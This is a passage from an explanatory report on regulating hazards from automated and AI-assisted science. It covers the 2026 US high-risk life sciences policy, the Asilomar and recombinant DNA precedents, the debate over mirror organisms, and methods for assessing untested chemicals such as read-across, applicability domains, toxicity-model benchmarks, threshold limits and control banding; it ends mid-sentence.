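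The policy allows purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" (broadly, a foreign country, institution or person that US officials regard as a security problem). Once a proposal includes plans to physically make a designed agent, the policy applies as it would to any other organism. King and colleagues could therefore have trained their models and generated thousands of genomes without review, but they would have needed to assess the project before synthesising any.

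Starting oversight at manufacture has practical advantages. No board could examine every design that a model produces, and officials do not have to define which software is dangerous. But the policy exempts a kind of research whose only product is information, even though it lists information hazards among the consequences that can make research dangerous.

In 2022 the government's biosecurity advisers were already discussing the risk from software that could help make a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller. The 2026 policy leaves this risk to a group of agencies that will monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the group has no stated deadline and no power to restrict anything. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without calling for a ban on its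 use in hazardous biological projects.

Self-driving laboratories fit this system as poorly as they fit the notices for Schedule I drug research, because the software chooses what to make after the researcher has classified the project. The policy does require continuous evaluation, and researchers must halt work that begins to look potentially dangerous. A researcher would probably have to attest to limits built into the laboratory, such as a harmless host and a fixed template. The policy does not specify whether that would be enough.

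### Too permissive or too restrictive

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, is much less enthusiastic about the 2026 policy than he was about the last one. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that its implementation could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". He has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade, so self-interest is unlikely to explain his criticism. The policy's wording also supports it, because almost everything depends on how agencies interpret "substantial", "non-trivial" and "significant".

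Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. That intention is hard to prove, and so is a chilling effect, because nobody counts the experiments that scientists decide not to propose. But the penalty for failing to recognise a dangerous result will probably deter some research, whatever the drafters intended.

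The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) also objected that the definitions were broad, the penalties high and the difference between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous. It complained that the policy treats as dangerous some work that followed all the previous rules. This objection is weaker because the previous rules had gaps, and any policy that closed them would do the same. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe, "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness."

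The best evidence of overreach so far comes from the 40 projects suspended in 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, and some involve antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese version of Reardon's article. Most of these projects seem unlikely to start a pandemic. However, NIH chose them under the 2025 order, and the new policy's second condition could end many of the suspensions. The suspensions show how officials applied a broad definition when they had no review process, so they suggest a risk in the new policy but don't yet show its effects.

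The government's main reply is that the new rules are simpler. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". It also says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit essential medical products. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

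A single policy now covers all agencies and all pathogens. Practitioners had found the 2024 version ambiguous too, but the new policy is hard to call clear. Researchers can check a list in minutes, whereas to apply the new definition they must forecast an experiment's result and its effects on society. The extra work may be justified because the definition covers organisms nobody has listed, but it makes worked examples and consistent decisions much more important.

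### Research without federal money

Privately funded research remains the largest gap. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require Congress to act, and an interagency group will explore further measures for privately funded work.

The policy narrows the gap that the Boston University case exposed. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must now check all of its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any privately funded projects that are dangerous or potentially dangerous. But the funding ban does not cover those projects. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks, and warned that not doing so may affect its chances of federal funding later.

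A company that never expects to apply for a grant has little reason to fear that warning. This matters for automated science because private companies built several of its best-known systems. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily decided to keep human pathogens out of its biology laboratory.

### The missing guidance

The policy required agencies to set up the national board within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. It gives two conflicting deadlines for their implementation guidance, 120 days (17 November) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. Universities must also set up their committees by 16 January, so they may have to recruit members before they know which projects the members will review.

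No agency appears to have issued its guidance on the gain-of-function policy by early December. NIH published guidance on 13 November, but for a separate policy on buying synthetic DNA. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker that includes notices up to 16 November, still listed the gain-of-function policy among future changes. Some practitioners have started without agency guidance. David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz circulated a draft white paper in September and asked colleagues to contribute examples, point out gaps and suggest edits.

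NIH is also considering broadening its laboratory safety rules, which have covered work with recombinant DNA for nearly 50 years and were later extended to synthetic DNA. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the rules would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research. They would depend more on an organism's hazard than on the technique that produced it. The comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH has not adopted the draft.

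The suspended projects have been waiting for well over a year. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The projects will then go through the new process, which could take another three months under the board's 90-day target.

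## Has a new kind of hazard ever been regulated before it existed?

The United States developed its gain-of-function policy after two laboratories had made the viruses that caused alarm. Biologists have twice tried to act sooner, based on reasoning alone. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, before it had hurt anyone. In 2024 another group called for a ban on making mirror organisms, which nobody yet knows how to build.

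### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and carried the virus's genes into people. Nobody knew, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group had no power to enforce the pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

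About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. Asilomar has since become the standard example of scientists regulating themselves. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the participants began drafting rules only after lawyers mentioned liability.

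NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded precautions on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed laboratory for the most dangerous work. Biological containment meant using a weakened host. Its middle level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to pass on the added DNA outside laboratory conditions.

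Researchers could use a less secure laboratory if they used a safer host, or the reverse. To put most kinds of monkey or human DNA into *E. coli*, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory and a host at the middle safety level, or a P3 laboratory and a host at the highest level. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

The guidelines bound only research with NIH funding. Some states and cities went further, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at its universities for several months. In the National Academies' workshop record *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo recalled that some of these local rules came before any federal ones.

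Scientists then tested the fear. In one set of experiments, a team at NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in the bacteria than in the virus itself. Other specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

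No known epidemic has come from this research. This owes little to the guidelines, since most of the work would apparently have been safe without them. They also did little lasting damage. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982, only eight years after the pause. The precautions were tolerable largely because they were graded and NIH loosened them in response to evidence. That evidence was available because the organisms existed and researchers could test them in containment.

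### Handed molecules

A mirror organism would be harder to test safely. Left and right hands have the same parts in the same order, but as the biologist Kate Adamala said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, "My left glove won't fit my right hand." Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality. The two forms have the same chemical formula but fit differently into other chiral molecules.

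Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life almost always uses only one. DNA contains right-handed sugars, and proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Its parts would still fit one another, so in principle it could live and divide like an ordinary bacterium. Evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse every molecule in an existing organism at once, so someone would have to build a mirror bacterium.

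The danger is that mirror bacteria might escape much of what controls ordinary bacteria. Immune cells recognise bacteria largely by the fit between molecules. To raise a strong antibody response, they also cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display the pieces to other cells, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. A healthy immune system clears the bacteria that regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, but it might not clear mirror bacteria. Phages could not infect them, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics would probably not bind to their targets.

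Mirror bacteria would have fit none of the usual hazard categories. Pathogen lists name organisms that have caused disease or are closely related to ones that have, but the mirror form of a harmless gut bacterium would be neither. Toxicity classes describe how a dose of a substance affects the body, and a mirror bacterium's molecules might be fairly harmless one by one. The hazard is that other organisms would fail to fight it off or eat it. Its synthetic DNA would probably bring it under EPA's review of commercial microbes, but that review largely exempts contained research, and the first successful experiment is the step that worries people most.

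### The 2024 warning

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few people pursued the point, and funders later treated mirror cells as an attractive scientific challenge. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as one of the best. The foundation awarded $4 million for the work. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes that "there was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room."

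Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was studying the risks of mirror cells at about the same time, with funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would tell him he was wrong. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists with the same hope. By early 2024 a larger group, including Adamala and others who had worked towards mirror cells, was trying without success to disprove the claim that the cells would be catastrophic.

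*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health. They wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading as an invasive species and causing lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They judged the technology to make one to be at least a decade away.

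Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders say they will not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent production of certain precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, and to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine.

This is stricter than Asilomar. The 1976 guidelines let most work go ahead in suitable containment, but Adamala and colleagues reject containment for mirror bacteria. They argue that laboratories have accidents, and that once one group had made a safely weakened version, others could copy the method without the safeguards.

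### Statements, meetings and one rule

The warning had wide effects within two years. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris that June, and the US National Academies held their workshop in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, though it cannot enforce one. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders ruled out paying for such work. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines" well before the technology is feasible.

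These statements are less independent than they look, because the many experts involved have mostly examined the same argument. The advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation set up to continue the discussion, consists of eleven people who co-wrote the *Science* article. The Fund asked for the National Academies workshop, and it runs the secretariat of the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, an international group that is drafting policy recommendations. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also relies heavily on the article.

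The first rule with penalties was a footnote in the U.S. Government's July 2026 gain-of-function funding policy that adds "creation of mirror organisms" to the banned outcomes. Mirror organisms did not exist yet, and no pathogen list had included a hazard before it existed.

The footnote is narrow, however, and does not define a mirror organism or mention precursors. Read literally, the policy's other condition still applies, so the policy covers a project only if it could also cause serious harm to society. A researcher who thinks mirror bacteria would die out quickly could argue that their project does not meet this condition. Reviewers would probably reject that argument, given the footnote's purpose, but a sentence stating that such projects always meet the condition would have settled the matter.

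### Where to draw the line

Almost nobody in the published debate defends making a mirror bacterium. But mirror molecules could be useful in drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and they are less likely to provoke an immune reaction. The WHO says they are "not a focus of concern". A mirror bacterium could manufacture them cheaply, but chemists can already make them in other ways.

Most of the argument is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror one could make long mirror proteins more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to an organism are fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, sees a "foundational gap" between a ribosome and a living cell, as Ornes reports, and thinks the medical benefits justify the work. Paul-Enguerrand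 Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes but could accept their use outside cells if researchers never put them into a cell.

In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND argues for a wider margin. He writes that someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do the basic research alone, so legitimate scientists should stop far enough from creating mirror life that nobody else can complete the work. He accepts that this may prevent some useful medicine from being developed. His reasoning is sound if the last steps are easy, but it does not establish where research should stop, because nearly all of synthetic biology brings mirror life a little closer.

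Charo advised the workshop to define terms first. Some bans on human cloning in the 1990s also covered harmless laboratory work because legislators had defined cloning badly. She also warned that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it amounts to a prohibition. The proposed ban on mirror organisms has such a criterion, "compelling evidence" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but nobody has specified what evidence would be enough.

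### The sceptics' case

Many critics think the alarm is premature. Zhu told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Biologists have not yet built even an ordinary cell from non-living parts. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would be viable or competitive outside controlled conditions. Adamala and colleagues concede that it would be worse at using many common nutrients.

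The immune argument is also open to question. Antibodies can bind to an enormous range of shapes, including those of synthetic chemicals. Some sugars called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and the immune system recognises both. A commenter on the online essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* put the chance at under 1% that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous to people than the bacterium it mirrors.

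Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, began with the same objection but changed his mind. He told Ornes that antibodies come late in an infection and that the cells that first detect bacteria use handed receptors, so the immune response might never start. This answers part of the objection, but it is still a prediction. Attendees at the National Academies workshop held widely different views on immunity and on survival in the wild, and several wanted experiments to reduce the disagreement. Researchers could test immune responses with mirror molecules alone, without getting any closer to making a mirror organism. Fady's group has published a list of such questions.

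Andy Ellington of the University of Texas ranks mirror organisms at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but even he suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Critics such as Zhu mainly object to halting early research, and they have a fair point that other unnatural molecules and organisms may pose risks that deserve the same attention.

The sceptics have shown that catastrophe is far from certain, but they have given little reason to make a mirror bacterium. That seems enough to justify the narrow ban, since almost nothing would be lost if they are right. It doesn't settle the dispute over ribosomes, where a mistaken ban could deprive patients of new drugs.

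### What made early action possible

The two cases share several conditions.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Mirror organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable laboratories | A small field whose leaders knew one another | None yet, and few make large mirror molecules |
| A hazard people could argue from known biology | Yes, though tests later showed they had overestimated it | Yes, though largely untested |
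| Time to act | Little, since the technique already worked | 10 to 30 years, by most estimates |
| A tolerable cost of stopping | A short pause, then graded precautions | Very low for organisms, higher for ribosomes |

Luck mattered too. A University of Minnesota researcher who had worked on mirror cells wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that she heard the concerns early only because she happened to do biosafety work. Public agencies paid for the research during the more than 30 years between the Purdue warning and the *Science* article.

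### When AI does much of the research

AI could weaken the first condition by supplying expertise that only a few specialists now have. The UN board expects progress to reduce costs and widen the range of people who might try. But getting materials can also be an obstacle. Ginkgo's staff found that no supplier stocked most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested. Mirror materials are much scarcer, so monitoring their sale could remain useful even if software made the design work easy. Monitoring would become harder if a successful mirror drug created a large ordinary market for them.

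Reasoning from known biology should remain useful as science is automated, and AI might improve it. In 2019 chemists did not know how much progress researchers building synthetic cells had made, and neither group had consulted immunologists. Someone using software to analyze all three literatures could plausibly have raised the question earlier. But mirror organisms are an unusually easy case, because a single feature, reversed handedness, predicts nearly all of the danger. A new catalyst or polymer rarely has such a feature. Dozens of experts also took more than two years to work through this one hazard, and they could not do that for every unusual design from an automated laboratory.

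The years of warning look the easiest to lose. The estimate of 10 to 30 years assumes that research continues at its current pace, and nobody can know how much faster research would shorten it. George Church of Harvard, one of the 38 authors, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, though that person would still be far from finishing. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect few reliable early signs that somebody is close to creating it. They conclude that governments should begin slow measures such as treaties and legislation now, and should work with China as well as allies.

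Stopping also depended on the scientists doing the work. Berg postponed his own experiment, and Adamala gave up a line of research she had found exciting. In a self-driving laboratory, the software continues towards its target unless its developer or operator has built in a condition for stopping. The decision therefore moves from the scientists to the companies that run the laboratories and supply the models, many of which have no federal grant to lose.

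## How can something with no test record be assessed?

People who decide whether an invention should go ahead often have to estimate its hazard before anyone has tested it. For a chemical, assessors can infer the hazard from similar chemicals that have been tested, calculate it from the chemical's structure, or set an intake limit low enough to be safe for almost any substance. They can also run quick tests on cells, or contain the chemical while they learn more about it. For an organism, they usually start with what is known about the strain it came from. Nearly all these methods compare the new thing with something familiar, so they are least reliable for the most unusual inventions.

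### Reasoning from relatives

Read-across means predicting the hazard of an untested substance from test data on similar ones. In the early years of the EU's REACH law, about 75% of companies' dossiers used it for at least one hazard, according to *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance*.

Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment*, set out six steps for the European Food Safety Authority:

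1. Define the question, including which effect matters and how much uncertainty the decision can bear.
2. Collect existing information on the untested substance, such as its structure, its solubility and how the body probably breaks it down.
3. Search databases for similar substances that have test data.
4. Check whether each candidate would behave the same way in the body, and drop those that would not.
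5. Predict the missing result from the remaining candidates.
6. Judge the uncertainty. If it is too high, get more data, starting with non-animal methods, or test the substance itself.

Software usually scores similarity in the third step. One common score, the Tanimoto index, is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 45 and they share 34, the score is 34/51, or 0.67. Bennekou and colleagues warn that no single score suits every case and that scores calculated from different sets of features are not comparable.

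Suppose the search finds three relatives that caused no harm in rats at daily doses of up to 20, 30 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The assessor could take the lowest figure as a precaution, use the figure for the closest relative, or average all three with more weight on the closer ones. The answers could differ by a factor of two or more, so the assessor has to justify the choice.

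A prediction is usually safer when the new substance falls between tested relatives than when it lies beyond them, but it can still fail. The solvent hexane damages nerves because the body converts it into a nerve poison. Pentane has one carbon atom fewer and heptane has one more, yet both cause little or no such damage. An assessor with data on only those two would have expected hexane to be harmless to nerves. Toxicologists call such a sharp difference in toxicity between similar substances an "activity cliff". Checking how the body breaks down each candidate, as the fourth step requires, could reveal the danger in hexane's case.

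Novelty causes more trouble than activity cliffs do. If a molecule has no close relatives, the assessor can lower the similarity threshold, but the search then finds substances too different to be informative. Bennekou and colleagues also note that test databases are large for DNA mutation and fairly good for skin allergy, but thin for cancer, reproductive harm and long-term toxicity. They add that similarity to substances proven harmless is good evidence of safety, but a lack of similarity to known poisons is no reason to dismiss a concern. An unprecedented molecule will often lack that similarity only because it is unlike any substance already tested.

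Their guidance does not cover nanomaterials, enzymes or complex mixtures. The third edition of the OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals* does cover metals and nanomaterials. This matters because comparing chemical identity alone can miss a hazard that comes from a material's form, as the case of carbon nanotubes showed.

### Predicting toxicity from structure

A statistical model can do something similar for thousands of molecules at once. Its developers describe each training molecule with numbers, called descriptors, such as its weight and how readily it dissolves in fat. They fit an equation that links these numbers to known test results, then apply it to new molecules. Newer models treat a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds and learn their own descriptors. Both kinds need data, but *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes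 chemistry's datasets as diverse, small and "fuzzy".

A model will produce a number for any molecule, however strange. Its applicability domain is the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable. A traditional way to check whether a molecule is inside is to calculate its leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with a row for each of the n training molecules, a column for each of the p descriptors and a column of ones. The list x is the corresponding row for the new molecule. Leverage rises as a molecule gets further from the centre of the training data. The average leverage of the training molecules is (p + 1)/n, and by convention modellers distrust a prediction if the new molecule's leverage is above three times that, or 3(p + 1)/n.

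Suppose a model has 30 training molecules and two descriptors, molecular weight and a fat-solubility score. The weights average 300 with a standard deviation of 50, and the scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. If the two descriptors are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to h = (1 + a² + b²)/30, where a and b are the new molecule's distances from the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The warning limit is 3 × 3/30, or 0.30.

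| New molecule | Weight | Fat solubility | a | b | Leverage | Inside the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 350 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | Yes |
| Second | 450 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.41 | No |

The full formula also detects unusual combinations of properties. A molecule with a weight of 375 and a fat solubility of 0.5 has a leverage of 0.18, which is within the limit. But if weight and fat solubility had a correlation of 0.8 in the training set, the molecule's leverage would be 0.78, because the set would contain almost no molecules that were both heavy and poorly soluble in fat.

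However, leverage depends entirely on the chosen descriptors. A molecule of average weight and average fat solubility has the lowest possible leverage in this model, 1/30, even if it contains an element that no training molecule had. Low leverage is therefore weak evidence that a molecule resembles the training molecules.

### Results on unfamiliar molecules

Developers have usually tested toxicity models on molecules picked at random from the same dataset as the training molecules, which tends to flatter the models because many test molecules have near-twins in the training set. Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín (2026), in *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery*, ran about 20 models on harder tests as well. The datasets covered mutation, cancer, liver and heart toxicity, and safety failures in clinical trials, among other effects. The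 score is a correlation between predictions and results, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These are the averages for two of the best models:

| Test molecules | KPGT | GeoDILI |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| New core structures | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| As dissimilar as possible | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Published later than the training data | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Across all the models, scores on the last two tests were about 0.10 lower than on the random one. The test on later molecules matters most for automated science because it is closest to real use. Most of the newer models were only slightly better than simple ones. The hERGAT model had the strongest bias towards catching toxic molecules, but it correctly cleared only 43% of the safe ones in the test on later molecules. That many false alarms would be even more burdensome where real hazards are rare.

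Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a harsher test in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*. They ranked groups of molecules by how far they were from the typical molecule and how few neighbours they had, and kept the most isolated fifth for testing. Across six properties, the error was a median of 87% higher than in an ordinary test on new core structures.

Only one of the six, liver injury, is a direct measure of toxicity. The model's score for it fell from 0.81 to 0.58 on unfamiliar molecules, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For whether a molecule enters the brain, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. A more powerful model scored 0.66 on the brain test, and its liver score fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, though that came from a single run. The liver dataset has only 475 molecules. The results are convincing evidence that scores fall on unfamiliar molecules,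 but how far they fall depends on the model and the property.

Other results look better, but they come from tests on new core structures, which seem to be a fairly mild form of novelty. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), a model's score for predicting brain entry fell only from 0.972 to 0.959 on such a test. Zheng and colleagues' model also did well on new core structures for the same property, but it failed on isolated molecules.

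*Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) concerns drug potency rather than toxicity. Its model scored 0.91 on both familiar and very dissimilar core structures, compared with 0.84 for random choices. It scored 0.88 on molecules from after 2015, which roughly halved its advantage over random choices.

A model would be much safer to use if it could reliably detect unfamiliar molecules, but Zheng and colleagues found that different measures of novelty often disagree, with an average correlation of only 0.32. The leverage formula doesn't work for the liver data because Zheng's team described each of the 475 molecules with 1,024 features. With more features than molecules, XᵀX has no inverse, so h can't be calculated.

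The researchers also tried several training methods meant to make models more robust, but none reliably reduced the error. They concluded that the problem is mainly a lack of data on unusual molecules. Self-driving laboratories could help if their operators made and tested unusual molecules as well as the ones likely to sell.

### An intake limit for untested chemicals

A different approach is to use the threshold of toxicological concern, a daily intake below which harm is unlikely for any chemical in a broad structural class, even one of the more toxic ones. Assessors need to know the chemical's structure and estimate how much of it people will swallow, but they don't need to test its toxicity.

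More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, give these limits for food in Europe:

| Class | Limit, micrograms per kg of body weight per day | For a 60 kg person, micrograms per day |
|---|---|---|
| I: simple structures that the body handles easily | 30 | 1,800 |
| II: intermediate | 9 | 540 |
| III: structures that suggest toxicity or give no reason to presume safety | 1.5 | 90 |
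| Organophosphates and carbamates (mostly pesticides) | 0.3 | 18 |
| Chemicals that may damage DNA | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

The limits for the three main classes come from animal studies of 613 chemicals. For each chemical, researchers took the highest dose that caused no harm in the most sensitive species. For each class, they then found the dose that was higher than only 5% of these no-harm doses, and divided it by 100 for safety. For Class III, dividing 150 micrograms per kilogram by 100 gives the limit of 1.5.

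*COSMOS next generation*, which describes a public toxicology database, gives the example of sodium 1-naphthalenesulfonate, a chemical in food packaging. The chemical falls into Class III, and people take in an estimated 0.35 micrograms per kilogram a day, less than a quarter of the limit for that class, so it passes. If its structure had suggested that it could damage DNA, the same intake would have been 140 times the limit. Different programs can assign the same chemical to different classes, and the COSMOS software displays a warning about this for chemicals of this type.

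In *Scientific Opinion of Flavouring Group Evaluation 411 (FGE.411)*, European assessors estimated that adults would consume 225 micrograms a day of a new Class III flavouring. That exceeded the limit of 90 micrograms, so they could not clear the flavouring by this route.

The limits have held up fairly well. *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* reports a check on 329 other chemicals that gave a Class III limit of 87 micrograms a day, almost the same as the original 90. The Class I limit came out at 1,000 instead of 1,800, though with a wide margin of error. Too few chemicals fell into Class II to check its limit.

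But many unusual substances do not qualify at all. European food assessors exclude:

- metals, compounds containing metals, and other inorganic substances;
- proteins and steroids;
- nanomaterials and radioactive substances;
- substances that build up in the body, such as dioxins and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs);
- the most potent groups of carcinogens, including aflatoxin-like and N-nitroso compounds;
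- mixtures that contain unknown structures.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is developing a replacement with six classes, but it has similar exclusions. It will not cover inorganic substances, proteins, polymers that do not break down in water, or substances with undefined structures, and it does not account for particle size (FDA, 2025).

These exclusions rule out most of the well-known products of automated science. GNoME's crystals and the A-Lab's powders are inorganic, Claude's binders are proteins, and a designed phage is not a single chemical. The method suits small organic molecules, which AI systems also produce in large numbers. But it assumes that a new molecule is about as likely to be potent as the chemicals in the database, which is not true of a molecule designed to act strongly on the body. Carfentanil, a relative of fentanyl, can affect people at a few micrograms,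 far below the Class III limit of 90.

### Testing in tiers

When calculation isn't enough, assessors can test in tiers, starting with the cheapest methods and continuing only if the answer is still unclear. They typically start with existing data and computer predictions, then run quick laboratory tests, such as the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a substance to see whether it causes mutations. Later tiers use lab-grown tissue or measure the activity of thousands of genes. Animal studies come last, for any questions that remain.

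Skin allergy is one of the more successful cases. An internationally accepted method combines three tests, which check in turn whether a substance binds to proteins, activates skin cells and activates immune cells. If the first two tests agree, their result is used; otherwise, the third test determines the result.

To convert the concentration at which cells react into a dose that a regulator can use, toxicologists model how the body absorbs and removes a substance. Pradeep (2026), in a presentation on sorting chemicals into categories of concern, calculated the steady blood concentration that a person would reach by swallowing 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. If that concentration is 2 micromoles per litre and cells react at 6, the matching dose would be about 3 milligrams per kilogram a day, assuming concentration rises in proportion to dose. For an untested chemical, the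 model's figures for absorption and removal may themselves be predicted from structure, so an error in the first tier can carry over into later ones.

Laboratory tests have applicability domains too. According to ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal protection groups, the OECD's combined method for predicting eye damage did not cover surfactants, the active ingredients of soap, until an update in June 2025. Substances that do not dissolve may never reach the cells in the dish. Many cell lines also lack the liver's enzymes, so tests that use them could miss a chemical like hexane, which becomes harmful only after the body converts it.

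Most tests are designed to detect a particular kind of harm, so they can miss others. Measuring gene activity is less restrictive because it can show an unusual pattern even when nobody expected the effect. The OECD has written a standard format for using such data to group chemicals, but toxicologists still have to work out whether an unfamiliar pattern means harm. Clean results in the early tiers are therefore a poor reason to stop testing a very unusual substance.

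### Containing what nobody has assessed

Control banding chooses precautions from a few broad bands instead of trying to find a safe exposure level. The assessor places a substance in a hazard band and estimates how much of it could get into the air. The band and the estimate together determine the precaution, which can be ordinary ventilation, local extraction or an enclosed system. Drug companies use this approach to protect workers who handle new compounds, and often treat a compound as potent until tests show otherwise.

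The CB Nanotool, which researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California developed for nanomaterials, has an explicit rule for missing data. Users score a material out of 100 for severity and again for the probability of exposure. An unmeasured property gets 75% of its maximum points. A material with no data at all therefore scores 75 for severity, and the recommended precaution is containment. Showing that the material dissolves easily or does not cause mutations would lower the score.

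This gives the maker a reason to run tests, whereas under the UN's chemical classes a maker loses nothing by not knowing a substance's hazards. Containment should also be cheaper in a self-driving laboratory than in an ordinary one, because robots can work inside a sealed enclosure.

But control banding protects people only where the substance is contained. It is a temporary safeguard during research and manufacture, and cannot make a wall panel or a food additive safe to sell. The usual bands are also based on the assumption that less material means less harm, which holds for most dusts and vapours but not for something that reproduces. To address this, NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA graded the host organism as well as the laboratory.

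### Comparing an organism with its parent

For a modified organism, assessors usually take the parent strain as the baseline, list what has changed and ask whether each change could make the organism more harmful. The bacterium in the hypothetical self-healing panel has a harmless parent, two deleted genes and one moved gene. An assessor would want to know:

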